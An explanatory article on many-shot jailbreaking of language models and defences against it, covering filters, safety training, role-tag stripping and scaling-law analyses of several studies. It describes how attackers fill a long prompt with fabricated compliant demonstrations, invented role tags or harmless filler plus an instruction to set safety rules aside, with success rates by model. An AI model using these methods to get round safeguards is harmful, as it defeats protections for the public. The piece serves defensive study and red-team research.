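# Defending language models against jailbreaks that use in-context learning: filters, safety training and architectural changes

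## What jailbreaks, filters and in-context learning are

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to produce something its developer tried to prevent. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting what comes next, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malicious software or a weapon. Kumari's November 2026 newspaper guide, *Explained*, describes several ways to get around a refusal, including role-play, disguised wording, a gradual approach over many messages, and a prompt filled with fabricated examples of an assistant complying. Fabricated examples are hard to defend against because they exploit the model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt, which users want it to have, and because they become more effective as the prompt gets longer.

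Some developers prevent jailbreaks much better than others. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

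### One request, from text to answer

When someone types "How long should I boil an egg?" into a chat window, the application adds other text before passing the question to the model. It starts with a system message, in which the operator sets out how the assistant should behave. It also marks each stretch of text with role tags, which identify the source as the system, the user, the assistant or a tool such as a search engine. It ends with a tag that opens the assistant's turn.

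Software then splits all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The role tags are usually special tokens of their own. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The system message, earlier turns, any pasted documents and the answer as the model writes it must all fit within this limit.

The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, in which the vector has 12,288 entries and passes through 96 layers of computation. The vectors that the layers produce are the model's activations. At the start, the vector for "boil" is the same in any sentence, but by the later layers it carries information about the egg and the question.

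Attention is the step that brings this information in. At every position a layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into weights:

w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query vector, and the sum runs over all positions m up to i. The layer multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total. Because the weights at a position sum to one, every extra token in the prompt takes a share of the same total weight. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so a role tag can affect the result only as another token, in whatever way the model has learned to use it during training.

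The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that ends the turn. The model generates a refusal the same way as any other reply, using words that training has made likely at that point in the text.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain that a model learns during training to treat system text as authoritative. It also learns that text under the assistant tag usually shows the model following instructions within its limits on harmful output, while text under the user and tool tags can be anything, including typos, insults and harmful requests. Enough contrary evidence elsewhere in the prompt can outweigh these learned associations.

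### Learning from the prompt

A language model given the text "bread → pain, moon → lune, sea → mer, house →" will very probably continue with "maison", even though the text contains no instruction to translate. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and each word pair is a demonstration, or shot. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets it as a form of pattern completion, which fits this example because the pairs change what is likely to come next.

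Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations for most tasks, which was as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training. With the French nouns, it must mostly be recognising the task, since it already knows French and the pairs only indicate which of its abilities to use.

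Fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a task, changes the model's weights and typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning avoids both. A firm that sorts complaints into nine categories of its own can paste a few dozen sorted complaints into the prompt, and can change the categories later by editing it. In the experiments of *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), performance kept improving beyond 2,000 demonstrations and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset.

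Such prompts need a long context window, and developers have made windows much longer. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the typical window at the start of 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Anthropic lists a window of 200,000 tokens for a model it released in November 2025, and its *Claude Opus 5* lists 1,000,000 for the 2026 model of that name. Customers quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* use the longer window to keep a whole security investigation in context or to carry out a plan with many steps in a spreadsheet.

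Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to get around safety training. The attacker puts many demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests in the prompt, then adds the real request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that five demonstrations did not work on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations, following a power law.

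Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when they gave models demonstrations of harmless tasks. They warn that if the same circuits in the model produce both effects, it may be hard to protect against the attack without damaging useful in-context learning. The similarity of the curves is only some evidence that the circuits are the same, but the possibility explains why defenders cannot simply switch in-context learning off. Anthropic points out that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but it would also stop users from working with long prompts.

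### Where a defence can act

Developers can defend a model with safety training, filters or architectural changes. Safety training changes the model's weights, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards some answers over others), until the model refuses harmful requests. A filter leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier, outside the process that produces the answer, which reads the prompt, the answer or both and can block them. Architectural changes alter how the model computes, such as what goes into an embedding, which positions attention can draw on, or what happens to activations between layers.

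Safety training and filters, the safeguards a user is likely to have met, differ mainly in which system makes the decision to refuse. After safety training, the same model both writes answers and refuses requests. Its refusals depend on token probabilities, so anything else in the prompt that shifts those probabilities can undo a refusal. A filter is a separate system that labels text rather than continuing a conversation, so demonstrations that influence the main model won't necessarily influence the filter, though they might. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that block harmful requests and outputs, and says that users can sometimes trick them too.

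Safety training adds almost no computation to a request, since the developer does it beforehand. A filter uses computation each time it runs. Automated safety checks run on every request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). If a filter needs a twentieth of the main model's computation per token, nobody would notice the extra work on a 200-token question. On a million-token prompt, the filter would add about as much work as the main model does on 50,000 tokens, and an operator will be tempted to let it read only part of the text.

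Filters are easier to replace than the models they protect. On June 12, 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic did not have to change the model itself. Retraining a model can also be quick. Ackerman and Panickssery retrained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, in one pass over about 4,000 examples. Finding out what else has changed takes longer, because new weights can affect every answer the model gives. Ackerman and Panickssery had to check afterwards that their model could still hold a conversation, learn from harmless demonstrations and answer innocent questions that merely look suspicious.

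When safety training makes a model too cautious, the user gets a polite refusal in the model's own words and can rephrase or explain. When a filter wrongly blocks a request, the application instead receives a normal response marked "refusal", usually with the policy area that triggered it, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*. The block can come before any output or in the middle of an answer, and the application can then retry the request on another model. Bricken and colleagues warn that retrying the same request on the same model triggers the block again, because the offending text is still in the conversation. In the chat application, the model switches automatically or, if the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses so that the user can edit the message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with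 Opus 5*.

An operator can also hide a filter from users. Fable 5's safeguards against helping to develop rival AI models were invisible at first. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that the company would make them visible.

If either defence errs the other way, the user sees an ordinary answer, and the developer may never learn of it.

### Counting the errors

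Research on these defences repeatedly uses four measures. The counts below are invented and describe a test of a safety-trained model with a filter in front of it, using 200 harmful prompts, all of them attack attempts, and 10,000 harmless prompts.

| Measure | What it counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall | Harmful inputs that the filter catches | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| False positive rate | Harmless inputs that the filter flags | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
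| Attack success rate | Attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that meet a refusal | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |

Unsafe recall and the false positive rate measure the filter alone, while the attack success rate and over-refusal measure the whole system. In this example, twenty harmful prompts got past the filter and the model refused eight of them, so twelve attacks succeeded. The filter also blocked 100 harmless requests, and the model declined another 200. A filter with mediocre recall can therefore be part of a system with a low attack success rate, so if a paper reports only one of these two numbers, readers can't infer the other.

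When attacks are rare, even a filter with a 1% false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of harmful requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Operators accept some false alarms on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that makes it harder for a harmful one to slip through, and it made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any earlier launch. The margin is adjustable. By August the company had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a less capable model.

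Kumari reports that in one test of Anthropic's classifiers with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but the rate is per attempt, and an attacker can try again. At the 6% rate in the table, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

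All four rates are averages over the prompts the tester happened to use. The filter could have caught 99 of 100 short prompts and 81 of 100 long ones, and the table would still show 180 catches. An attacker who can choose the prompt's length will choose long prompts, so we also need to know which defence still works as prompts get longer.

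## How harmful demonstrations gain force with number

Anil and colleagues made the basic measurements of many-shot jailbreaking, most of them on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. Newer models have replaced it and the other four they attacked, so the success rates don't show what an attacker could do today. Later researchers have kept using the curve that links success to the number of demonstrations.

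The experiments covered misuse questions in four categories, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and innocent questions to which the harmful response was an insult. For the misuse questions, a classifier decided whether each answer complied, and it agreed with human labels in about 98% of 2,000 test cases. The attack success rate on these questions rose as follows:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
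|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The number of demonstrations needed varied considerably with the type of request, although these results are usually summarized as no effect at five demonstrations and a consistent effect at 256. About eight demonstrations were enough to get insults half the time, but requests for violent or hateful content still failed more than half the time at 205. The success rate on the misuse questions had not levelled off at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. On the psychopathy questions, around 128 demonstrations were enough for the attack to work on all five models, which came from four developers. A separate part of the team, using its own code, got consistent results on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

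### A power law with an intercept and an exponent

Success rates are a poor way to measure a weak attack. Eight demonstrations achieve almost nothing in the table, but they may already have made a harmful answer a thousand times more likely than it was. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text. A probability of 50% is an NLL of 0.69, 1% is 4.6, and one in a million is 13.8. They gave the model n demonstrations and a question, read off the probability of a harmful answer they had prepared in advance, and averaged the NLL over many questions. The results followed a power law:

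NLL = C · n^(−a) + K

K is the value that NLL approaches as n grows. C is the gap between NLL and K at one demonstration. The exponent a sets how fast that gap shrinks, with each doubling of n dividing it by 2^a. If K is zero, a plot of NLL against n with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line with slope −a. C sets the line's height at n = 1, so it is called the intercept. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the likelihood of success with no demonstrations, which is slightly loose because the formula has no finite value at n = 0. An appendix to their paper replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted number. This version stays finite at zero and fits short prompts well.

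An invented example shows why the difference between C and a matters. Suppose a harmful answer is one word long, with K = 0, C = 8 and a = 0.5. With one demonstration, the NLL is 8, a probability of about 0.03%. With 16 demonstrations it falls to 2 (14%), and with 64 it falls to 1 (37%). Now suppose one defence doubles C and another halves a.

| Demonstrations | NLL with no defence | NLL with C doubled | NLL with a halved |
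|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1 |

If an attacker needs 64 demonstrations to bring the NLL down to 1, doubling C raises that number to 256 and halving a raises it to 4,096. With K at zero, the number needed is (C/NLL)^(1/a), so changing C multiplies it and changing a raises it to a power. At 250 tokens each, 256 demonstrations take up 64,000 tokens and fit easily into a current context window, but 4,096 would take up slightly more than a million.

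A short test would miss this, because the defence that doubles C looks better with one demonstration and the two look the same with 16. This is the main reason to judge a defence by its effect on the exponent a, and to measure it on long prompts. It is also why Anil and colleagues were discouraged to find that safety training mostly raised C and left a unchanged.

A large enough C would have the same effect in a window of fixed length. Raising it from 8 to 64 also forces the attacker to use 4,096 demonstrations, and Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for products with a bounded window. But developers keep lengthening the window, and an attacker can lower C again by combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak. Merely reducing the exponent doesn't prevent this. In the example with a halved, another jailbreak that halved C would cut the number of demonstrations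 needed from 4,096 to 256. Only an exponent close to zero removes the gain from length altogether. Failing that, a higher K would cap the gain. With K = 2, the probability of the one-word answer would never exceed 14%, however long the prompt.

NLL also has a weakness because it measures the probability of one particular text. If a harmful answer is 260 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one in five, the NLL is about 418, yet the model might comply every time in slightly different words. On the misuse questions, NLL was still in the hundreds at 64 demonstrations, when between 14% and 37% of attempts succeeded. NLL can also fall without many attacks succeeding. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that NLL fell steadily in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most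 of the range. A defender can therefore use the slope of the curve to see whether demonstrations are still having an effect, but its height can't replace a count of harmful answers.

### What moves the curve

Anil and colleagues then varied the attack to see which parameters of the fitted law would change. Altering the role tags changed the intercept substantially but the exponent hardly at all. The attack was no weaker and, if anything, worked better, perhaps because safety training had covered only the usual format. A defence that looks for the standard dialogue layout would therefore not affect the in-context learning itself.

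Measurements of a model's activations suggest how it handles an unfamiliar chat format. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at the unfamiliar labels became similar to those at the real user and assistant tags, until each label matched the right speaker. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, an order the model had not seen in training. The model had learned the format in context as well as the behaviour, so a role tag may not keep its meaning through a long prompt.

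Demonstrations did not always have to match the topic of the harmful request. When the target was a request for deceptive content, demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but a mix of demonstrations from every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations of deception. For most other targets, a mismatch reduced success, but success still rose with the number of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues take this as a sign that a long and varied enough prompt might work for almost any request. A more modest conclusion for defenders is that blocking demonstrations on the most dangerous topics won't stop attacks on those topics.

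Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster. The exponent grew with the number of parameters, so a larger model needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. For an older family of models, however, a formula with the same exponent for every size fit well on two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, with size affecting only the floor. That formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so there may be no general rule about size.

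The harmless tasks that gave the same kind of curve included logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions. To see why such different tasks would share a law, Anil and colleagues worked through a toy model. Its early layers condense each demonstration into one vector. A single attention head then gives all n vectors equal weight, averages them and passes the result to the later layers, which write the answer. An average of n random vectors typically misses the long-run average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The misses point in all directions and cancel out to a first approximation, so what remains is the effect of their square, which is proportional to 1/n:

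expected probability after n demonstrations ≈ limit + b/n

Here b is a constant that depends on how much the demonstrations vary and how sharply the later layers respond. When the limit is above zero, NLL has the same 1/n term, so it follows a power law with an exponent of 1.

Attention to the first token in the prompt can also produce the same term, since that token's share of attention shrinks roughly as 1/n as demonstrations accumulate. Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models work in either of these ways. But because neither derivation depends on what the demonstrations contain, they show that the law does not require a special circuit for bad behaviour.

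### Demonstrations as evidence

A different explanation treats each demonstration as evidence about which kind of assistant is speaking. A language model learns from text by many kinds of writer, and it predicts the next words better if it can tell which kind it is continuing. Suppose that there are only two kinds of assistant, one that refuses harmful requests and one that complies, and that at the start the odds are a million to one in favour of refusal. Suppose too that a demonstration of compliance is twice as likely to come from the compliant kind. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration then doubles the odds of compliance:

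odds of compliance = (1 / 1,000,000) × 2ⁿ

After 10 demonstrations, the odds of the compliant assistant are about 1 to 1,000. They are about even after 20 and about 1,000 to 1 after 30. If safety training made the compliant assistant a thousand times less likely at the start, the attacker would need only ten more demonstrations. If the developer could instead reduce the weight of each demonstration from 2 to 1.1, the attacker would need 145 to reach even odds. At a weight of 1, no number of demonstrations would be enough. The starting odds correspond roughly to the intercept, and the weight to the exponent.

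*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves a theorem based on this kind of reasoning. Within its framework, if a model has a nonzero probability of some behaviour, some prompts will bring it out, and the probability of success increases with their length. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it is therefore not safe against an attacker who can choose the prompt. Anil and colleagues note that the proof assumes the model does Bayesian inference over its context. The proof also shows only that such prompts exist, so an attacker still has to find one that fits in the context window.

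The two-assistant model does not produce a power law. In the example, the NLL of compliance is 13.8 with no demonstrations, 6.9 with 10, 0.67 with 20 and 0.001 with 30. It falls by about the same amount with each demonstration until the odds are near even, then drops rapidly towards zero. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 has no such drop, because halving the NLL always takes four times as many demonstrations. On logarithmic axes, the measured curves are close to straight lines, whereas this one bends sharply downwards.

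The sharp drop comes from assuming that the hundredth demonstration is as informative as the first and that every question starts with the same odds of being answered. Both assumptions are probably wrong, because later demonstrations partly repeat earlier ones and a model may be far more reluctant to answer one question than another. The drop would be much more gradual when averaged over questions that the model starts answering after very different numbers of demonstrations.

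Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, built a more flexible version and tested it. The probability p of another answer of the demonstrated kind after n demonstrations is

p = [ρ₊ P₊^(κn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(κn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(κn) + ρ₋ P₋^(κn)]

The priors ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the probabilities of each kind of behaviour before any demonstrations. P₊ is the probability of a harmful answer under the demonstrated behaviour, and P₋ is its probability under the alternative. The efficiency κ (K in the original) sets how much of an update one demonstration produces. If κ were 1, a single demonstration should be enough to shift the model to the demonstrated behaviour, because a refusing assistant would hardly ever write a harmful answer. Claude 2.0 needed dozens or hundreds, which a κ well below 1 can explain. As n grows, p approaches P₊ whatever the priors were.

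Arora and colleagues first fitted this law to small models they had trained on artificial sequences, where they knew the true priors. When they fitted it to the whole curve, it did about as well as a power law, with a normalised error of 0.0279 against 0.0274. When they fitted each law to only the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian law predicted the rest better, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062. That would be useful to a defender who can run only short tests.

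The advantage mostly disappeared on seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All the laws tested had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

Besides fitting the data, the Bayesian law has parameters that can be interpreted. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after its developer had trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the model's probability for that behaviour still rose close to certainty, and the attack worked. On this interpretation, the training left the model's ability to behave harmfully intact and only made harmful behaviour less likely at the outset. Their experiments with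 artificial models suggest that heavier or different training can change this. Preference training, which contrasts good outputs with bad ones, also altered what the models had learned about each behaviour, but it damaged the favoured behaviour along with the others.

### When the filler is harmless

In both the averaging model and the Bayesian account, the attack's force comes from what the demonstrations show. Kim and colleagues tested that assumption by filling the context window with harmful demonstrations, harmless ones, a mixture, ordinary essays or meaningless placeholder text. They followed this filler with one of 50 requests, chosen because models had refused them when asked plainly. The tests covered six main models from the Llama and Qwen families and windows of up to 128,000 tokens. They ran each test five times, with the examples in a different order each time. GPT-4o judged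 the answers and was about 96% accurate in a check on 500 samples.

In most of these tests the prompt also opened with an adversarial instruction to set safety rules aside. With that instruction in place, the attack success rates were:

| Model | No demonstrations | 512 harmful | 512 mixed | 512 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 87% | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 14% | 1% | 4% |
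| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3% | 85% | 68% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that context length is the main factor and the harmfulness of the examples matters little. In two of the six models, a full window of harmless demonstrations sharply raised the success rate, from 3% to 33% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 10% to 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. No account based only on harmful evidence predicts that. But in Llama-3.1-70B, harmful demonstrations did more than twice as much damage as harmless ones. The other four models did not break down at full length, and one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, refused more often with a full window than with an empty one.

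The results with a plain, helpful opening instruction are easier to interpret because the demonstrations were the only attack. As harmful demonstrations increased from 256 to 512, the attack's success rate rose from 4% to 78% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 10% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt grew from about 64,000 tokens to the full 128,000 over the same range. These jumps do not resemble a smooth power law.

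To separate length from number, Kim and colleagues also filled the window with either fewer, longer demonstrations or more, shorter ones, again with the adversarial instruction. In Llama-3.1-70B, 128 harmful demonstrations succeeded 4% of the time when they took up about 32,000 tokens and 88% of the time when they filled the window. Filling the same window with 2,048 short ones produced a success rate of 80%. Once the window was full, the number of demonstrations evidently made little difference in that model. This comparison can't show that length alone was responsible, because the longer demonstrations also contained more harmful text. The harmless demonstrations are better evidence for the effect of length alone.

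Length cannot fully explain the effect either. Under the adversarial instruction, one harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised the success rate in Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%, but after 256 such exchanges the rate had fallen to zero. Perhaps the model learns from a single ordinary answer to keep answering, which would be a very general kind of in-context learning. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that models pick up a tendency to respond whatever the content.

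The surge near 128,000 tokens may have a separate cause. The Llama models' context window ends there, and Arora and colleagues left out the last tenth of each model's window because many models deteriorate in it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a much longer window, showed no such surge when Kim and colleagues tested it with its filters off. The success rate was 13% to 14% with no demonstrations, 31% with 512 harmful ones and 3% with 512 repeated harmless ones. So refusals may weaken as a model nears its own limit on how much text it can handle.

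The two studies also disagree about whether mixing topics makes the demonstrations more effective. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage, and suggest that the source of the examples could explain the difference. They took most of their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. If novelty matters, a defence that works against published examples may do worse against new ones.

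If prompt length contributes to the attack's success, an exponent fitted to harmful demonstrations mixes two effects, because each added demonstration also lengthens the prompt. A tester can separate them by putting the same request after harmless text of the same length. For Llama-3.1-70B, that control would show a 33% success rate, which a defence aimed at harmful demonstrations might not reduce. Training may even shift the vulnerability from harmful demonstrations to harmless ones. Before instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B was vulnerable to harmful demonstrations and robust to harmless ones. The trained version was more resistant to harmful demonstrations but less resistant to harmless ones.

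A filter that looks for a long series of harmful answers will miss attacks that fill the context window with harmless exchanges or placeholder text. It can stop these attacks only by recognising the one harmful request at the end or the answer that follows. It is still unclear how often a long innocent document weakens refusals when there is no attacker, because nearly all the tests with harmless filler also included the adversarial instruction.

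## Training the model to resist the demonstrations

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, so the simplest defence against many-shot jailbreaking would be to extend that training or add attacks to it. Anil and colleagues tried three versions of this on models from the Claude 2.0 family and tracked the intercept and exponent of the power law during training. In all three, the intercept rose and the exponent hardly changed. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery trained a smaller model on longer attacks and flattened the curve completely in most of their tests.

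### Three attempts on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues began with ordinary safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce approved answers. In reinforcement learning it writes its own answers, which a second model scores. They applied both methods to general dialogues between people and an assistant and measured the attack at several stages. As training went on, harmful answers became less likely when the prompt held few demonstrations or none, but each further demonstration still raised their probability as fast as before. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling. The text makes clear that it rose.)

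Part of that rise could have been an artefact. Reinforcement learning can change a model's effective temperature, which is a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible words. If a model puts more probability on its most likely words, all other text gets a higher NLL, whether it is harmful or not. Anil and colleagues checked for this by recalculating the curve for insults at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. Even the best setting, 1.3, reversed only a small fraction of the rise in the intercept. Most of the rise must therefore have had another cause, presumably that training had made the model less prone to insulting people.

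General dialogues probably contain few long runs of harmful examples, so the model may never have learned how to treat them. Anil and colleagues therefore put the attack into the training data. Each prompt held between one and ten demonstrations. The demonstrations' questions, their answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, and in all eight combinations the model was trained to give a harmless final answer. They ran supervised training on up to about 1.07 billion tokens, then tested the model with as many as 30 demonstrations. The probability of a harmful answer without demonstrations had fallen, but the exponent was largely unaffected, so the model could still pick up a harmful pattern from its prompt.

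Reinforcement learning on attacks raised the intercept but left the exponent unchanged, though it might have done better because it penalises the model for its own mistakes. Anil and colleagues trained for 200 steps on a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training mix with attacks of up to ten demonstrations. Some of these attacks were likely to work at first, so the model would write harmful answers and receive low scores for them. Varying the share of attack prompts, up to half of the mix, made no qualitative difference. K, the floor that NLL approaches in very long prompts, did not change noticeably in any of the training runs.

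When the exponent a is small, even a modest increase in the intercept C can still delay an attack considerably. If K is zero and a is 0.1, raising C by 10% multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by 2.6, and raising it by 50% multiplies the number by 58. But context windows have grown 250-fold since early 2023. At the same exponent, a developer would have had to raise C by 74% to offset that growth, and would have to raise it again when windows get longer.

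Anil and colleagues concluded that none of the training they tried gave lasting protection. They did not rule out that a qualitatively different kind of training might, but they expected one without side effects to be hard to find.

### Longer attacks and stripped role tags

Ackerman and Panickssery worked with the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted an addition to existing safety training that required few resources, and stopped at about 4,000 examples because more didn't improve results further in pilot runs.

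Some attacks in the training set contained 8 to 49 demonstrations of harmful questions with compliant answers, and the rest contained 8 to 65 demonstrations of innocent questions with insulting answers. Every attack ended with the assistant refusing a harmful question or answering an innocent one politely. Only this last answer counted in the training, so the model read the harmful demonstrations but did not practise writing them. For the remaining examples, Ackerman and Panickssery used ordinary conversations of up to 40 exchanges and a few number sequences to continue, to protect the model's conversational ability and its in-context learning.

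They also tried training the model to predict the fake assistant's answers as well, hoping it would learn to tell a fake assistant from the real one. This flattened the curves remarkably well, and the checks for side effects looked good. But they abandoned the method because it trained the model to predict harmful text and might have taught it to behave that way.

Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags, and half used invented ones inside a single user turn. The invented tags covered the case where the operator hosting the model uses another defence, which Ackerman and Panickssery call input sanitization. The operator deletes any role tags from the user's text before the model reads it, so the attacker has to mark the speakers in some other way, and the model has to infer what the marks mean.

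Stripping works only if the operator controls the format of the prompt. Some developer interfaces let a customer submit the earlier turns of a conversation, including the assistant's, so a false history can have genuine tags. Anil and colleagues note that the basic form of the attack needs this kind of access, which ChatGPT and Anthropic's chat application did not give. Stripping also can't protect a model whose weights are public, because whoever runs the model decides whether to do it. Safety training changes the weights themselves, so its effects are present wherever the model is run, although anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training.

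Ackerman and Panickssery tested the defences with up to 48 demonstrations. Two of their test sets contained new examples of the kinds used in training, and two came from other sources. For each set, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the NLL per token. The slopes below appear to be per doubling of the number of demonstrations, since that reading reproduces the values they report at 48. A negative slope means more demonstrations make a harmful answer more likely.

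| Test set | Tags stripped, no extra training | Extra training, real tags | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults, same source as training | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

With training, three of the four slopes are zero or slightly positive, so additional demonstrations did not help the attacker in those cases over this range. The exception is the set of harmful questions from the training source, where one would expect training to work best. On those questions, the attack still grew stronger as demonstrations were added, about half as fast as it did against the untrained model with stripped tags. Stripping tags without training flattened the curve significantly on all three sets of questions but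 did not change the slope for insults, which was −0.013 with or without stripping.

The model's answers improved more than one would expect from the slopes. Two language models judged the answers to the longest prompts, which held 48 demonstrations for most sets and 28 for the third source. With no defence, the share of inappropriate answers, averaged across the two judges, was 45%, 29% and 21.5% on the three sets of questions and 96.5% on insults. Stripping alone reduced it to 1% or less on the questions but left it at 63.5% on insults. Training alone reduced it to 4% or less on every set. Adding stripping to the training made little difference to the answers, though it raised the NLL of the harmful ones. These results favour training for an operator who can use only one of the two.

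The model's resistance improved about as much on both sets of harmful questions from outside the training data as on the familiar ones, so it had learned more than a list of questions to refuse. A defence that worked only on its training questions would be of little use, because an attacker can write new ones.

### How far the training would hold

On questions from the training source, the attack should eventually succeed again. To estimate how many demonstrations this would take, Ackerman and Panickssery used the success rates of other versions of the model to find the NLL at which inappropriate answers start to appear. They put it at about 1.0 per token, which has a logarithm of zero. On the trained model's line, the logarithm of the NLL starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.011 or 0.013 each time the number of demonstrations doubles, so it reaches zero after roughly 8 or 9 doublings. Their estimate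 is about 2⁸, or 256 demonstrations, which would take up some 32,000 tokens.

They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. However, Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. An attacker could therefore fit the 256 demonstrations into a prompt four times over, so the projected failure is well within the length the model can process. Ackerman and Panickssery's limit of 48 demonstrations also covers only about a sixteenth of that length.

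The projection could also be wrong in the other direction, because it depends heavily on the value at which inappropriate answers begin. The untrained model with stripped tags had already fallen to −0.06 at 48 demonstrations, yet only about 1% of its answers were inappropriate. If −0.06 is the real threshold, the steeper slope reaches it at about 5,000 demonstrations, which would not fit in 128,000 tokens. The trained model might resist the attack throughout its context window or start to fail a quarter of the way through, and only a test with longer prompts would show which is true.

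### Whether the two studies conflict

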